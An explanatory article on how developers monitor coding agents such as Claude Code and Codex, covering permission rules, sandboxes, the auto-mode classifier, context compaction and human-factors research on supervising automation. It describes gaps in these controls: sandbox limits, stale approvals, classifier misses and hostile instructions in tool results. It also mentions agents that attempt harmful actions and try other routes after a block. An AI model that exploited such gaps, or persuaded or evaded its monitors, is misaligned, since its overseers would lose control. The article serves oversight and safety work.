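# How Users Judge and Monitor What an Autonomous Coding Agent Is Doing

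## What the state of a coding agent is

A coding agent is a language model that carries out software tasks by repeatedly calling tools, such as a shell, a file editor or a browser. Among the best known are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Earlier coding assistants completed a line or block of code inside an editor, and the programmer saw each suggestion before accepting it. An agent instead takes on a whole task. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes an ideal case in which the developer delegates a task, the agent carries out a sequence of actions in the code base, and the developer reviews the resulting change as they would a human colleague's.

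In between, the agent may run dozens of commands on her machine, under permissions she granted last week and instructions somebody else wrote. To supervise it, she must know what those permissions and instructions are, what could start the agent again, and what it has already done. These facts make up the agent's operational state at a given moment.

### Model, harness and loop

The model only produces text. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs its tool calls, applies permission rules and stores the session, so nothing changes on disk until the harness runs a tool. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from 2026, lists the belief that the model executes a tool directly as a common misunderstanding. The slides divide a single step among three layers: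 the model chooses an action, the harness checks it against policy and passes it on, and the operating system runs the process.

*What makes a harness a harness* (De Macedo, 2026) proposes four conditions that a system must meet to count as a harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; management of what enters and leaves the model's context; and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying instructions. The last condition matters most to a supervisor, because an agent that promises in the chat to stay away from the production database can still access it unless a rule in the harness prevents this.

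Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The harness sends the model this request, along with standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model's output either ends the turn with a message to the user or contains a tool call, which is a structured request for one action, such as running the test suite. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, then runs it, refuses it, or pauses and shows the user an approval prompt. Once the tests have run, the harness adds their output to the text so far and queries the model again. Later calls may search for the source file, read it, edit it, and run the tests again. The number of checks on each call differs between products. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, counts three permission layers in Claude Code and four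 in Codex.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineer's account of Codex, notes that a single turn could include hundreds of tool calls. In a smaller example from the UT Austin slides, one typed prompt leads to six separate operating-system processes, while the terminal shows a single interaction.

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) write the loop out as an algorithm in *Context Compaction Theory*, and report that Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and two other popular agents share its core. The harness keeps a collection $I$, which at first holds the fixed instructions and the tool descriptions. It adds the user's message to $I$ and then repeats these steps:

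1. Shorten $I$ if it no longer fits the model's input limit.
2. Query the model, $(R, T) = \text{LLM}(I)$, where $R$ is the response and $T$ a possibly empty set of tool calls.
3. Add $R$ to $I$.
4. Run each call in $T$ and add the results to $I$.

When $T$ comes back empty, the repetition ends and the harness shows $R$ to the user.

In this bare form, the user sees only the final response. The designers of the harness decide what else, if anything, appears on the screen while the loop runs, from a one-line notice to a full listing of edits.

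### Four questions about a running agent

A user can ask four questions of an agent at any moment, and each picks out one part of its operational state.

The permissions in force determine what the agent may do now. They include the permission mode, a setting that controls which tool calls run at once, which need approval and which the harness refuses. They also include rules for particular commands and any sandbox, which limits the files and network a process can reach. The operating system enforces the sandbox separately from the permission rules, though the user may be able to approve exceptions to it.

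*What has the agent read?* Its inputs are everything that has entered the context window, which is the text the model can take into account at one step. The user's messages are usually a small part of that text.

A coding agent's state includes its triggers, which are events that start work without a new request, such as a scheduled time or a new issue in the project's tracker.

The session history shows what the agent has done. Its main source is the transcript, the stored record of the session's messages, tool calls and results.

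Tirmazi and colleagues use "internal state" more narrowly, to mean the working material from which the harness builds the model's next input. This includes the inputs and much of the history. It need not include a schedule that will start a different session tonight or a permission rule in a settings file.

### One developer's day

Suppose a developer is working on a web application in a repository on her laptop. She runs Claude Code in Manual mode, in which the harness asks before file edits and shell commands. At 9:30 a.m. she asks the agent to fix the failing tests. An approval prompt shows the command `npm test` and offers four answers: yes; yes, and don't ask again for `npm test *`; yes, and switch to auto mode; no. She picks the second. A colleague wrote the project's `CLAUDE.md` file, which the harness loads as standing instructions to the agent. Early in the session, she types an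 instruction to leave the billing folder alone. Some weeks ago, she set up a job in the desktop app that checks the project's dependencies for updates at 2 a.m. each night and runs the tests. By mid-afternoon, the session has outgrown the context window, and the harness has compacted it once, replacing its earlier parts with a summary.

At four o'clock she looks at the chat window, which shows the last few exchanges. All four questions have definite answers at that moment.

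The agent may now run `npm test` with any arguments. According to Anthropic's documentation on permissions, the harness saves this approval to a settings file at the root of the repository, and it applies to future sessions anywhere in that repository. If she had approved a file edit in much the same way, the approval would have expired at the end of the session, according to Anthropic's table of approval types. The two approvals last for very different times even though the prompts and answers are similar, and by four o'clock both prompts have scrolled out of view. The command `/permissions` opens a dialog that lists every rule and the file it comes from.

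What the agent has read is harder to guess from the chat. The colleague's instruction file entered the context window before the developer typed anything, and the harness reread it from disk after the compaction. But the summary may have dropped her own sentence about the billing folder. Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way and advises users to put lasting rules in the instruction file. The transcript on disk still contains her sentence, so if she finds it there, she may wrongly conclude that the agent is still following it. Tirmazi and colleagues describe this as a general pattern in deployed agents, which keep the full history in storage but act only on the compacted version. She can run `/context` to see what the context window currently contains by category, including which instruction files loaded.

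The chat window shows no sign of the nightly job. According to Anthropic's page on scheduled tasks, the desktop app starts a new session for it, independent of any she has open and with its own permission mode. If the laptop is asleep at two o'clock, the app starts one catch-up run when it wakes, so the job can begin at nine in the morning alongside her own session. The approval she gave for `npm test` while watching one session should also cover the job, even though nobody is watching it, because it runs in the same repository.

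She can find what the agent has done in two places. The harness has written each message, tool call and result of today's session to a file under her home directory. Last night's run has a separate transcript, which she can open from the history list on the job's page.

### Recorded state and legible state

Each of those answers exists in some file or on some page, so the agent's state is recorded. But it is legible only if a user can read it correctly, in the time available, from what the tool shows. This depends on who is reading and when. An engineer with an hour after an accident may reconstruct a session exactly from its transcript, but the same transcript is of no practical use to a developer who has a few seconds to answer an approval prompt.

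Anthropic's *Explore the context window* shows how much of a coding agent's context the user doesn't see. It simulates a session in which a user asks the agent to fix a login bug, and marks each item that enters the context window as shown in the terminal, reduced to one line, or invisible. Of the 36 items, 8 appear in full, 12 as a single line, and 16 not at all. Nearly 8,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) load before the user's request, which is 45 tokens long. When the agent opens the main source file, the user sees the file's name and the model receives 2,400 tokens of its contents. At the end, the conversation is compacted into a summary that replaces it, and the user sees a short notice but not the summary. The session is a teaching example with representative figures, so the proportions will differ in real sessions.

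Printing an agent's entire state would not help much, because the full contents of every file would bury the one line that mattered. Users also need to know what the labels mean. For jobs that run on its servers, Anthropic lists past runs with an outcome for each, and warns that "succeeded" describes how the session ended, so a run can be marked "succeeded" even if the agent never completed the work. Users also can't assume that different tools keep records in the same way. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), which compares five harnesses, found that Codex appends its records to a text file, OpenCode uses a database and OpenHands CLI stores a sequence of events.

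*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, concludes that people often understand agents mainly through what they can see. If so, a developer's understanding of an agent will tend to leave out whatever the interface doesn't show, even if the harness has recorded it.

A feature list describes what a product can do, such as run jobs on a schedule, confine commands to a sandbox, or remember approvals. It differs from both recorded and legible state because it is the same whether or not a particular developer has a job due tonight or a sandbox switched on.

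### Why the question grew in 2025 and 2026

Coding agents went from academic prototypes to established products within about a year. Robbes and colleagues estimate that 15 to 20 per cent of GitHub projects had adopted them to some extent, although most of these products had come out in 2025. They infer this from traces that agents leave in repositories, such as configuration files and commit signatures, and caution that such data is partial. As models improved, agents also worked for longer between human messages, which leaves users with more to find out each time they check.

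Some developers now run several agents at once. An agent can hand part of a task to a subagent, which has its own context window and returns a summary, so most of what the subagent reads never reaches the main conversation. Claude Code also has an experimental feature for teams of agents, in which separate sessions share a task list and message one another. The developer then has to answer the four questions for each session, and the answers may differ.

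Coding agents also began to work out of the user's sight. Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* announced jobs that run on the company's own infrastructure without the user's laptop being open, such as one that takes the top bug from a tracker at 2 a.m. each night, attempts a fix and opens a draft pull request (a proposed change for others to review). Another program or an event on GitHub can also start such a job, and the job's commits and pull requests carry the user's name. Users can also schedule prompts within an ordinary session. According to Anthropic's *Run prompts on a schedule*, reopening an old session restores most of its unexpired scheduled prompts.

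Approval prompts have become less common. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, in which a classifier model decides on most actions instead of the user. Prompts were tiresome, but they showed the user each command before it ran. If the developer in the example had started her morning in auto mode, the harness would probably have run `npm test` without asking her, so she would have had no saved approval to forget.

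## What research on supervising automation predicts

Pilots and plant operators became supervisors of machines decades before programmers did. By the 1980s, an airliner's computers could fly most of a route and a chemical plant's controllers could hold a process steady, while a person watched and stepped in if something went wrong. Psychologists studied how well people did this job, and each of their main ideas yields a prediction that researchers could test on developers who supervise coding agents.

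### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them, so far as their task requires it. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) divides it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. Someone can succeed at one level and fail at the next, as when a pilot reads a falling altitude correctly but doesn't realise that the aircraft will hit a ridge. Endsley identifies attention and working memory as critical limits on situation awareness.

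For example, the developer with the failing tests perceives the mid-afternoon compaction if she sees the short notice in the terminal. She understands it if she knows that the agent may no longer have her sentence about the billing folder. She projects its effect if she realises that the agent may edit that folder the next time a failing test leads there. Her saved approval for `npm test` raises the same difficulty. She can perceive the rule by running one command, but to understand it she must know that it outlasts the session, and to project its effect she must connect it with the nightly job.

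If Endsley's scheme applies to coding agents, developers should do worse at each successive level. A researcher could interrupt a session without warning, hide the screen and ask which permission mode is on, what that mode allows, and what would happen if the agent now tried to delete a file. More people should answer the first question correctly than the last, and the gap should widen in long sessions, when there is more to remember. If people who couldn't name the mode predicted its effects as well as those who could, that would be evidence against the theory.

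### The right action in the wrong mode

A slip is an action the person did not intend. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and sorted them by cause. In a mode error, the person misjudges the situation and does what would have been right if their judgment had been correct. Norman's example is an experimental text editor with separate modes for typing text and giving commands. A writer who typed the word "edit" in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript and could not undo the damage.

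Simple editors changed mode only when the user changed it. Aircraft automation can also change mode by itself, such as when the plane reaches a target altitude. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested how well pilots kept track of these changes. Twenty airline pilots each flew a simulated hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737 trainer. Fourteen already flew the 737, and six were finishing their training on it.

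Just before takeoff, Sarter and Woods asked each of 20 pilots how he would abort at 40 knots. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back, unless he disconnects it. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it. Of the four who did, one thought it was standard procedure and did not know what it prevented. Only one of the 20 could predict every mode indication that would appear during the takeoff roll. Some who had missed the step could correctly describe the autothrottle's behaviour afterwards. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning that the pilot can recite a fact but fails to use it when it matters. A quiz on a coding agent's documentation would therefore probably overestimate how well people judge a live session.

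One action can also have two effects. According to Sarter and Woods, the pilot in the 1990 Bangalore crash selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target. Doing so at that point also put the aircraft into a mode where the engines went to idle and the automation ignored altitude limits. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

One answer to the approval prompt in the running example has a similar double effect. "Yes, and switch to auto mode" approves one command and changes how the harness treats all the later ones. A developer who picks it to get past a single prompt may go on expecting the harness to behave as it does in Manual mode. An hour later, she asks the agent to clear out old test data, expecting to see each deletion before it happens, but a classifier now makes most of the approval decisions. She could also make the opposite mistake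 and go to lunch believing that the agent can work alone, when it will spend the hour waiting at a prompt.

Users should therefore make more mode errors when the mode changed as a side effect, or through a new default in an update, than when they chose it themselves. A researcher could test this by having one group choose a mode, putting another group in the same mode through a side effect or an update, and asking both what the harness will do with the next command.

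The cockpit study also suggests that people are slow to notice when something disappears from a display. During the final approach, the researchers switched off the glideslope, the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, which removed its indicator from the display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking directly at that display. Sarter and Woods conclude that making something disappear may be a poor way to signal a fault. In auto mode, the most obvious sign that the user no longer reviews each command is that the prompts stop. When compaction drops an instruction, no gap appears on the screen. Users are likely to be slower to notice these changes than ones that produce a visible message.

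Experienced pilots were less likely than trainees to enter a new target and forget to engage a mode that would act on it. Five of the six trainees did this at least once, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But the two groups did not differ much on the aborted takeoff, which pilots seldom encounter in ordinary flying. People who use a coding agent every day will probably also handle its everyday settings well, but do little better than newcomers on rare events, such as a scheduled job that runs late because the laptop was asleep.

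In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) blames such failures on inadequate feedback rather than on automation itself. If he is right, a clearer display should reduce mode errors without reducing the agent's autonomy.

### Monitoring as leftover work

A clearer display helps only if somebody looks at it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that automation leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These are typically watching for faults and taking over when one occurs, and people are poorly suited to the watching. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what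 they are. An approval prompt has the same weakness, since a user can approve an action without reading the prompt.

The half-hour figure may not transfer directly to coding agents, because an agent's terminal is seldom still and the rare event is one dangerous command among hundreds of ordinary ones. Bainbridge's other objection to monitoring applies more closely. A plant installs a computer because the computer makes certain decisions faster than the operator and takes more factors into account. The operator therefore can't check those decisions as they happen and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She argued that if a person must follow the details, the computer has to work by methods and at a speed that the person can follow, even when this is less efficient.

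A developer whose agent makes hundreds of tool calls in a turn is in the same position as an operator supervising an automated system. She will probably judge the agent by the outcome, checking that the tests pass and the changed code looks sensible. She is therefore likely to catch a wrong result more often than a harmful step that leads to a correct result. If the agent reads a file of passwords while looking for the cause of a bug and then fixes the bug correctly, she won't be able to tell from the finished code that it read the passwords.

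Bainbridge also observed that people need time to understand a process before taking it over. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn what the process was doing. Someone who has to act at once must rely on minimal information. A developer who returns to a session after an hour should therefore answer an approval prompt less accurately than one who has been following along, and the difference should shrink if she has a few minutes to catch up. This matters most for people with several sessions open, because they keep returning to sessions they haven't been following.

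Running several sessions can also lead to complacency, which means checking a system less than it warrants because it usually works. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. On this account, complacency comes from how people divide limited attention, so telling developers to be more careful should help little. A developer who watches three agents, or writes her own code while one runs, should miss more of an agent's errors than she would if it were her only task. She should also be more likely to miss an error that follows 50 clean tasks than the same error in the second task.

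*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review with case studies from three fields, found that Bainbridge's ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable. It added a new irony from cloud computing, where cheap computing resources can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures to use them.

A more recent reply, *The ironies of human factors* (2025), objects to treating human variability as a liability that designers should remove or control. It argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without people's ability to adapt. For coding agents, this suggests that people will notice some failures in ways no designer planned, as when a colleague wonders why the developer committed code at 2 a.m. An experiment that tests only the official displays would miss these catches and underestimate how well supervision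 works.

### Disclosing plans and reasons

Slides hosted by NASA set out a dilemma for designers: the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the worse the trouble when it fails. The remedy they propose is transparency, meaning that the system shows its operator what it is doing and why. Chen and colleagues turned this idea into the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which they describe in *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency for Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*. Endsley's levels concern what a person knows. Chen's concern what the interface tells that person:

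- Level 1 covers the agent's current actions and plans.
- Level 2 covers its reasoning.
- Level 3 covers the outcomes it projects.

An approval prompt that shows only `npm test` is at Level 1. It would reach Level 2 if it added that the command is meant to check the agent's last edit, and Level 3 if it added that the tests will overwrite a local database.

Mercado and colleagues tested whether such additions help in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Participants directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, an automated planner recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Every participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the planner was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions, so participants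 had to know when to overrule it.

Operators performed better as the planner disclosed more, and they also trusted it more and rated it as more usable. Their workload and response time did not increase. Earlier research had found that transparency improved performance but required more effort and time from operators, so Mercado and colleagues presented the lack of such increases as their main advance.

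Results were more mixed in related experiments where the interface also showed how uncertain the agent was. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding this information did not raise trust any further. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), operators performed better when the interface showed uncertainty, even though it seemed less usable. A tool maker who chose between two displays by asking users which they preferred could therefore pick the one they perform worse with.

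If these findings carry over to coding agents, a prompt that gives a reason and an expected effect should help users reject bad actions without slowing them down much. The benefit should be largest when the user knows something the agent doesn't, such as that the billing code is about to move to another team. Caution is warranted because much of this evidence comes from the group that built the model. Mercado's participants also had to compare two plans on every mission, which gave them a reason to read what the planner disclosed, while a developer can approve a command without reading anything.

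### Getting used to warnings

Habituation is the loss of attention to a prompt or warning that a person has seen many times. Researchers have a very large sample of it from web browsers, which show a full-page warning when a site may carry malicious software or imitate another site to steal passwords. Browsers also warn when they cannot verify a site's security certificate, which is meant to prove the site's identity. The user can turn back or click through. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, observed more than 25 million such warnings using data collected by Firefox and Chrome.

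Users clicked through about 10 per cent of Firefox's malware and phishing warnings and 25 per cent of Chrome's. They clicked through 33 per cent of certificate warnings in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome. Security specialists had widely believed that users ignored all such warnings. Akhawe and Felt concluded that warnings can work, and that a user's experience of a warning can strongly affect how the user responds.

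Firefox and Chrome may attract different users, which weakens the comparison between them as evidence about design. Google later avoided this problem by running experiments within Chrome. When it released a redesigned certificate warning that visually steered users towards the safe choice, the share who turned back rose from 37 to 62 per cent.

Repetition is a separate influence. Akhawe and Felt advised designers to limit how many alerts users see, and the press picked up the idea of warning fatigue. But a high click-through rate doesn't by itself show habituation. Many certificate warnings concern harmless sites with a badly configured certificate, so clicking through is often the right decision. Most approval prompts likewise concern harmless commands, so someone who approves 99 in 100 may have read every one.

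A test of habituation therefore has to measure how often users approve harmful requests. If users habituate, those who see a dangerous command after 50 ordinary prompts should approve it more often than those who see the same command after five. Showing fewer prompts, or making the dangerous ones look different, should reduce the gap. Researchers have since measured attention to coding-agent prompts directly.

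### Where a coding agent differs from a cockpit

A cockpit has many more modes than a text editor, and Sarter and Woods counted at least five ways to change altitude. But the manufacturer fixes the modes in advance and a manual can list them, so a pilot who knows the active mode and its targets can in principle work out what the aircraft will do. A developer who knows a coding agent's permission mode can predict how the harness will treat a command if the agent asks for it, but not which command will come next, because the model chooses the actions.

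A coding agent can change what a fixed approval rule allows, whereas an autopilot doesn't rewrite its own modes in flight. `npm test` runs whatever the project's test script contains at the time, so if a user approves the command in the morning and the agent then edits the script, the same approval covers a different set of actions by the afternoon.

Pilots also train for their equipment and must qualify on it, while a developer can install a coding agent in a minute and get different defaults with the next update. Developers therefore probably monitor their agents less well than the cockpit findings suggest. Some pilots in the study entered a new target and assumed that the system would pursue it, as a human colleague would. Developers have more reason to make that assumption, because a coding agent answers them in ordinary sentences.

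But developers usually face less time pressure. Bainbridge noted that a process can be shut down automatically if doing so is cheap and simple, whereas an aircraft in flight needs somebody to stabilise it. A developer can usually stop an agent and can often restore earlier files from version control, which stores past versions of the code. Most of her mode errors should therefore be harmless. The serious ones will involve actions she can't undo, such as sending a message or deleting records from a live database.

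These differences affect how researchers should test the third level of awareness. It would be fairer to test whether developers know which commands the harness would run without asking for approval, because the permissions in force largely determine that. Scoring developers on predicting the agent's next command would be unfair, since even the people who built the agent can't do that reliably.

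## How permissions are set, enforced and displayed

Whether a coding agent's command runs without a permission prompt depends on settings that several people may have made at different times. An administrator may have banned some commands last year, a colleague may have added rules to the project, and the developer may have approved something this morning. Products also differ in how they decide when to ask for permission. Claude Code starts with the command the agent wants to run, while Codex runs commands in a sandbox and asks mostly when the agent needs to leave it.

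### The layers and their order

In Claude Code, administrators set an organisation's policy through managed settings, which they deploy to developers' machines. Users and projects have their own settings files, and a user can also grant permissions for one session when starting it or when answering a prompt. The settings can contain three kinds of rule. An allow rule lets a matching tool call run without a prompt, an ask rule forces a prompt, and a deny rule blocks the call.

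Anthropic sets out the order in which the harness applies these rules. When the agent requests a tool call, the harness:

1. refuses the call if any deny rule matches it, whichever file the rule comes from;
2. otherwise asks the user if an ask rule matches;
3. otherwise runs the call if an allow rule matches;
4. otherwise follows the permission mode.

If the call is a shell command and the sandbox is on, the operating system then limits what the command can access. A few actions, such as deleting the user's home directory, have an extra check that no allow rule can bypass.

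The order in which rules apply does not depend on how specific they are. If a user denies all `aws` commands and allows `aws s3 ls`, the harness still blocks `aws s3 ls`. Someone reading the rules could easily assume that command is allowed, because in everyday language an exception overrides the general rule.

Since deny rules come first, developers can tighten their organisation's policy but can't loosen it, even with a command-line option. Administrators can also disable particular permission modes, or make the managed rules the only ones that apply. The harness ignores allow rules that come with a repository until the user accepts a dialog listing them, but it applies the repository's deny and ask rules at once, because they only restrict the agent. A hook, which is a command the harness runs automatically at a fixed point in a session, can also block a call, but its approval doesn't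 override a deny or ask rule. On machines that no organisation manages, an extension the user has installed can change some of these outcomes.

OpenAI describes two layers of control for Codex. The sandbox mode sets what commands can technically do, such as where they can write, and the approval policy sets when Codex must ask for approval. OpenAI lists three common approval policies. Under `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under `on-request`, it works inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under `never`, it doesn't ask. An organisation can limit which sandbox modes are available, and an example configuration from OpenAI allows only read-only access and writing within the workspace.

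GitHub Copilot users can approve each action by hand, let a model approve some requests, or allow everything, according to *GitHub Copilot lets AI approve its own terminal commands* (Rojas, 2026). Administrators can prohibit either of the last two modes and choose the default for new sessions. If policy prohibits the default, the session starts with manual approval.

### One push to a remote repository

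Suppose the tests now pass and the agent requests `git push origin main`, which sends the developer's commits to the main branch of a shared repository. Her colleagues may build on them within minutes, so a mistake there is harder to undo than one on her laptop.

Claude Code looks for a deny rule first. If her company's managed settings deny pushes, the harness refuses the call, whatever she has approved. If an ask rule covers `git push`, she gets a prompt, even in auto mode. If only an allow rule covers it, the push normally goes ahead. With no matching rule and the sandbox off, the outcome depends on the permission mode, as Anthropic describes:

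| Permission mode | What happens to the push |
|---|---|
| Manual | The user gets a prompt |
| Accept edits | The user gets a prompt, because this mode covers only file edits and some simple file commands |
| Plan | The classifier usually decides; if auto mode is unavailable, the user gets a prompt |
| Auto | The classifier decides, and by default allows an ordinary push to the current repository |
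| Don't ask | The harness refuses the push |
| Bypass permissions | The push runs at once |

Two sessions on the same laptop can therefore treat the same push differently. Suppose a developer has two windows open in one repository, so both use the same saved rules. She left the first in Manual mode. In the second, she chose "Yes, and switch to auto mode" an hour ago to get past a prompt. When she asks each agent to push its work, the first shows her the command and waits for approval, while the second pushes without asking. The visible difference beforehand is a label in the status bar, "manual mode on" or "auto mode on". If a script ran Claude Code with nobody present, recent versions would refuse the push by default. Such runs start in Manual mode unless the script sets another mode, and the harness refuses any call that needs approval.

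She can also type "don't push" in the auto mode window. The classifier should then block pushes until she lifts the restriction in a later message. But the harness doesn't save her instruction as a rule. The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so the restriction can be lost if compaction removes her message. Anthropic recommends a deny rule when she needs a guarantee. Two auto mode sessions with the same labels and rules may therefore block different actions because of what she typed in them.

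With the sandbox on, the push also needs network access. The sandbox allows no sites at first, so the harness prompts her about the repository's host the first time a command needs it. In auto mode, the classifier reviews the host together with the command. The remote server may still reject the push if it protects the main branch.

Codex would handle the push differently. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, network access is off by default, so the push can't reach the server from inside the sandbox. Under `on-request`, Codex should prompt her for approval to go outside the sandbox. Under `never`, it can't prompt her, so the push should fail. If she has given Codex full access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts, the push should run immediately.

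### Why a sandbox is different from an approval

The harness checks approval rules before a command starts, relying mostly on the command's text. The operating system enforces the sandbox while the command runs, so the sandbox still applies even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* points out.

The saved approval for `npm test`, for example, still applies after the agent has edited the test script. The sandbox would block the new version from writing to a folder outside the project, and from contacting an outside server unless someone had allowed that server. Anthropic warns that a rule about a command isn't a security boundary around the program it names.

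A sandbox doesn't block unwanted actions within its limits, so a sandboxed command could still delete the whole project folder. By default, sandboxed commands can also read almost everything on the computer, including stored passwords and keys, until the user excludes them. A guide from the University of Vermont explains that Claude Code can reach a user's files through shell commands or through built-in file tools that run inside Claude Code itself. The shell sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, not the built-in tools, so Anthropic doesn't consider it sufficient on its own for fully unattended runs.

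Turning on the sandbox can also remove approval prompts. A setting called auto-allow lets sandboxed shell commands run without approval, on the reasoning that the sandbox contains them. This applies in Manual mode too, so the status bar can show "manual mode on" while the agent changes project files through shell commands without asking. In Plan mode, however, the usual checks on shell commands still apply. An ask rule for all shell commands doesn't usually restore the prompts, but a narrower one for `git push` does. Auto-allow is easy to confuse with auto mode, a separate setting that relies on a classifier instead of the sandbox.

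A user may also believe that the sandbox is on when it isn't. Anthropic explains that if the sandbox can't start, for example because a software package is missing, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without the sandbox. An organisation can make Claude Code refuse to start instead. A developer who enabled the sandbox months ago and overlooked today's warning would still have the right setting but would wrongly think the sandbox was running. She could check by opening the `/sandbox` panel, which shows whether anything is missing.

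### How long an approval lasts

A plain "Yes" at a Claude Code prompt covers one action. Longer approvals differ in how long they last. For example, an approval of `npm test` can outlast the session, while an approval to edit files expires when the session ends. Some prompts offer only the one-time approval because, according to Anthropic, the harness offers a longer one only when the prompt can show everything it would allow. When a command line joins several commands, one answer may save up to five rules.

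In auto mode, a developer can lift some, but not all, of the classifier's blocks by approving the blocked action in her next message. She must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a forced push would overwrite. Her approval covers only that one action unless she says it should continue to apply.

The keyboard shortcuts allow a mode error of the kind Norman described. Pressing Shift+Tab normally moves the session to the next permission mode, but when a plan is waiting for approval, it approves the plan and the agent starts work. Someone trying to leave plan mode may authorise the edits they wanted to postpone. Anthropic tells users to press Escape first. In an earlier version, pressing Shift+Tab in the field for adding a comment to an approval also approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment, which Anthropic has since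 changed.

The developer can run `/permissions` to list the saved rules, even while the agent is working. If she removes a rule, the change applies from the agent's next tool call. But a listed rule may not be in force. In bypass permissions mode, allow rules have no effect because almost everything runs anyway. In auto mode, the harness suspends allow rules that are broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores them when she leaves the mode. Neither mode changes the settings file, so she can't tell from the file alone which rules apply. The documentation doesn't specify whether the dialog also lists approvals that last only for the session, which the harness never writes to that file.

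To find out what the agent may currently do, a user has to combine several displays. The status bar shows the mode, `/permissions` shows the rules, `/sandbox` shows the boundary, and any restriction the user has typed is somewhere in the conversation. The same command may work differently in another product. In Copilot's command-line tool, `/permissions` is where a user turns on assisted permissions, while *Codex CLI Granular Approval Policies and the Auto-Review Subagent* (Vaughan, 2026) describes the Codex command of the same name as a way to switch approval settings during a session.

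### How auto mode decides

In auto mode, the harness still applies deny, ask and allow rules first. It then allows most read-only actions and most edits within the project without review, except edits to sensitive files such as the agent's own settings. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands, network requests and the tasks the agent hands to subagents.

A narrow allow rule, such as one for `npm test`, stays in effect in auto mode, so the classifier never reviews the commands it approves. Anthropic offers a setting that suspends all allow rules for shell commands while auto mode is on. The classifier then reviews these commands too, which adds a short wait each time.

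The classifier works from the user's messages, the project's instruction files and the agent's tool calls, except simple lookups. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the harness removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to approve an action. It also removes tool results, because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions, and a separate check scans those results before the agent reads them. Because of these omissions, if the agent asks to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

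By default, the classifier blocks actions such as production deployments, mass deletion of cloud storage and force pushes, which overwrite a branch's history. Users can lift many of these blocks by specifically asking for the action. According to Anthropic, "clean up the repo" doesn't authorise a force push, but "force-push this branch" does. Other rules, including the one against sending private data to outsiders, apply whatever the user says.

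The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to err towards blocking. If it would block the action, it checks again, this time reasoning step by step. In Anthropic's early tests, the second check reduced the share of 10,000 ordinary tool calls that were wrongly blocked from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The full process missed 17 per cent of 52 harmful actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Fifty-two cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the classifier has since moved to a newer model. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. Users who give vague instructions may therefore be granting more permission than they realise.

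When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually tries another approach. The user gets a notification and can find the blocked action in the `/permissions` dialog, where she can let the agent retry it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. Her approval therefore permits one action and also ends the prompting, a double effect like that of the altitude selection Sarter and Woods described.

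In unattended sessions, where there is no user to ask, the original design ended the run once it reached either limit. Under the current rules, the harness refuses the action and the agent carries on, so a finished run may have skipped some of its steps. If the agent tries to delete a critical folder such as the home directory, the terminal shows a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and the harness refuses the deletion if nobody answers. A developer who was away during the countdown may therefore find no prompt waiting, even though the agent tried to delete a critical folder.

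### From preview to default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for its Team plan. Users had to turn it on; by default, Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presented it as a safer alternative to skipping all permission checks, but still recommended using it in isolated environments.

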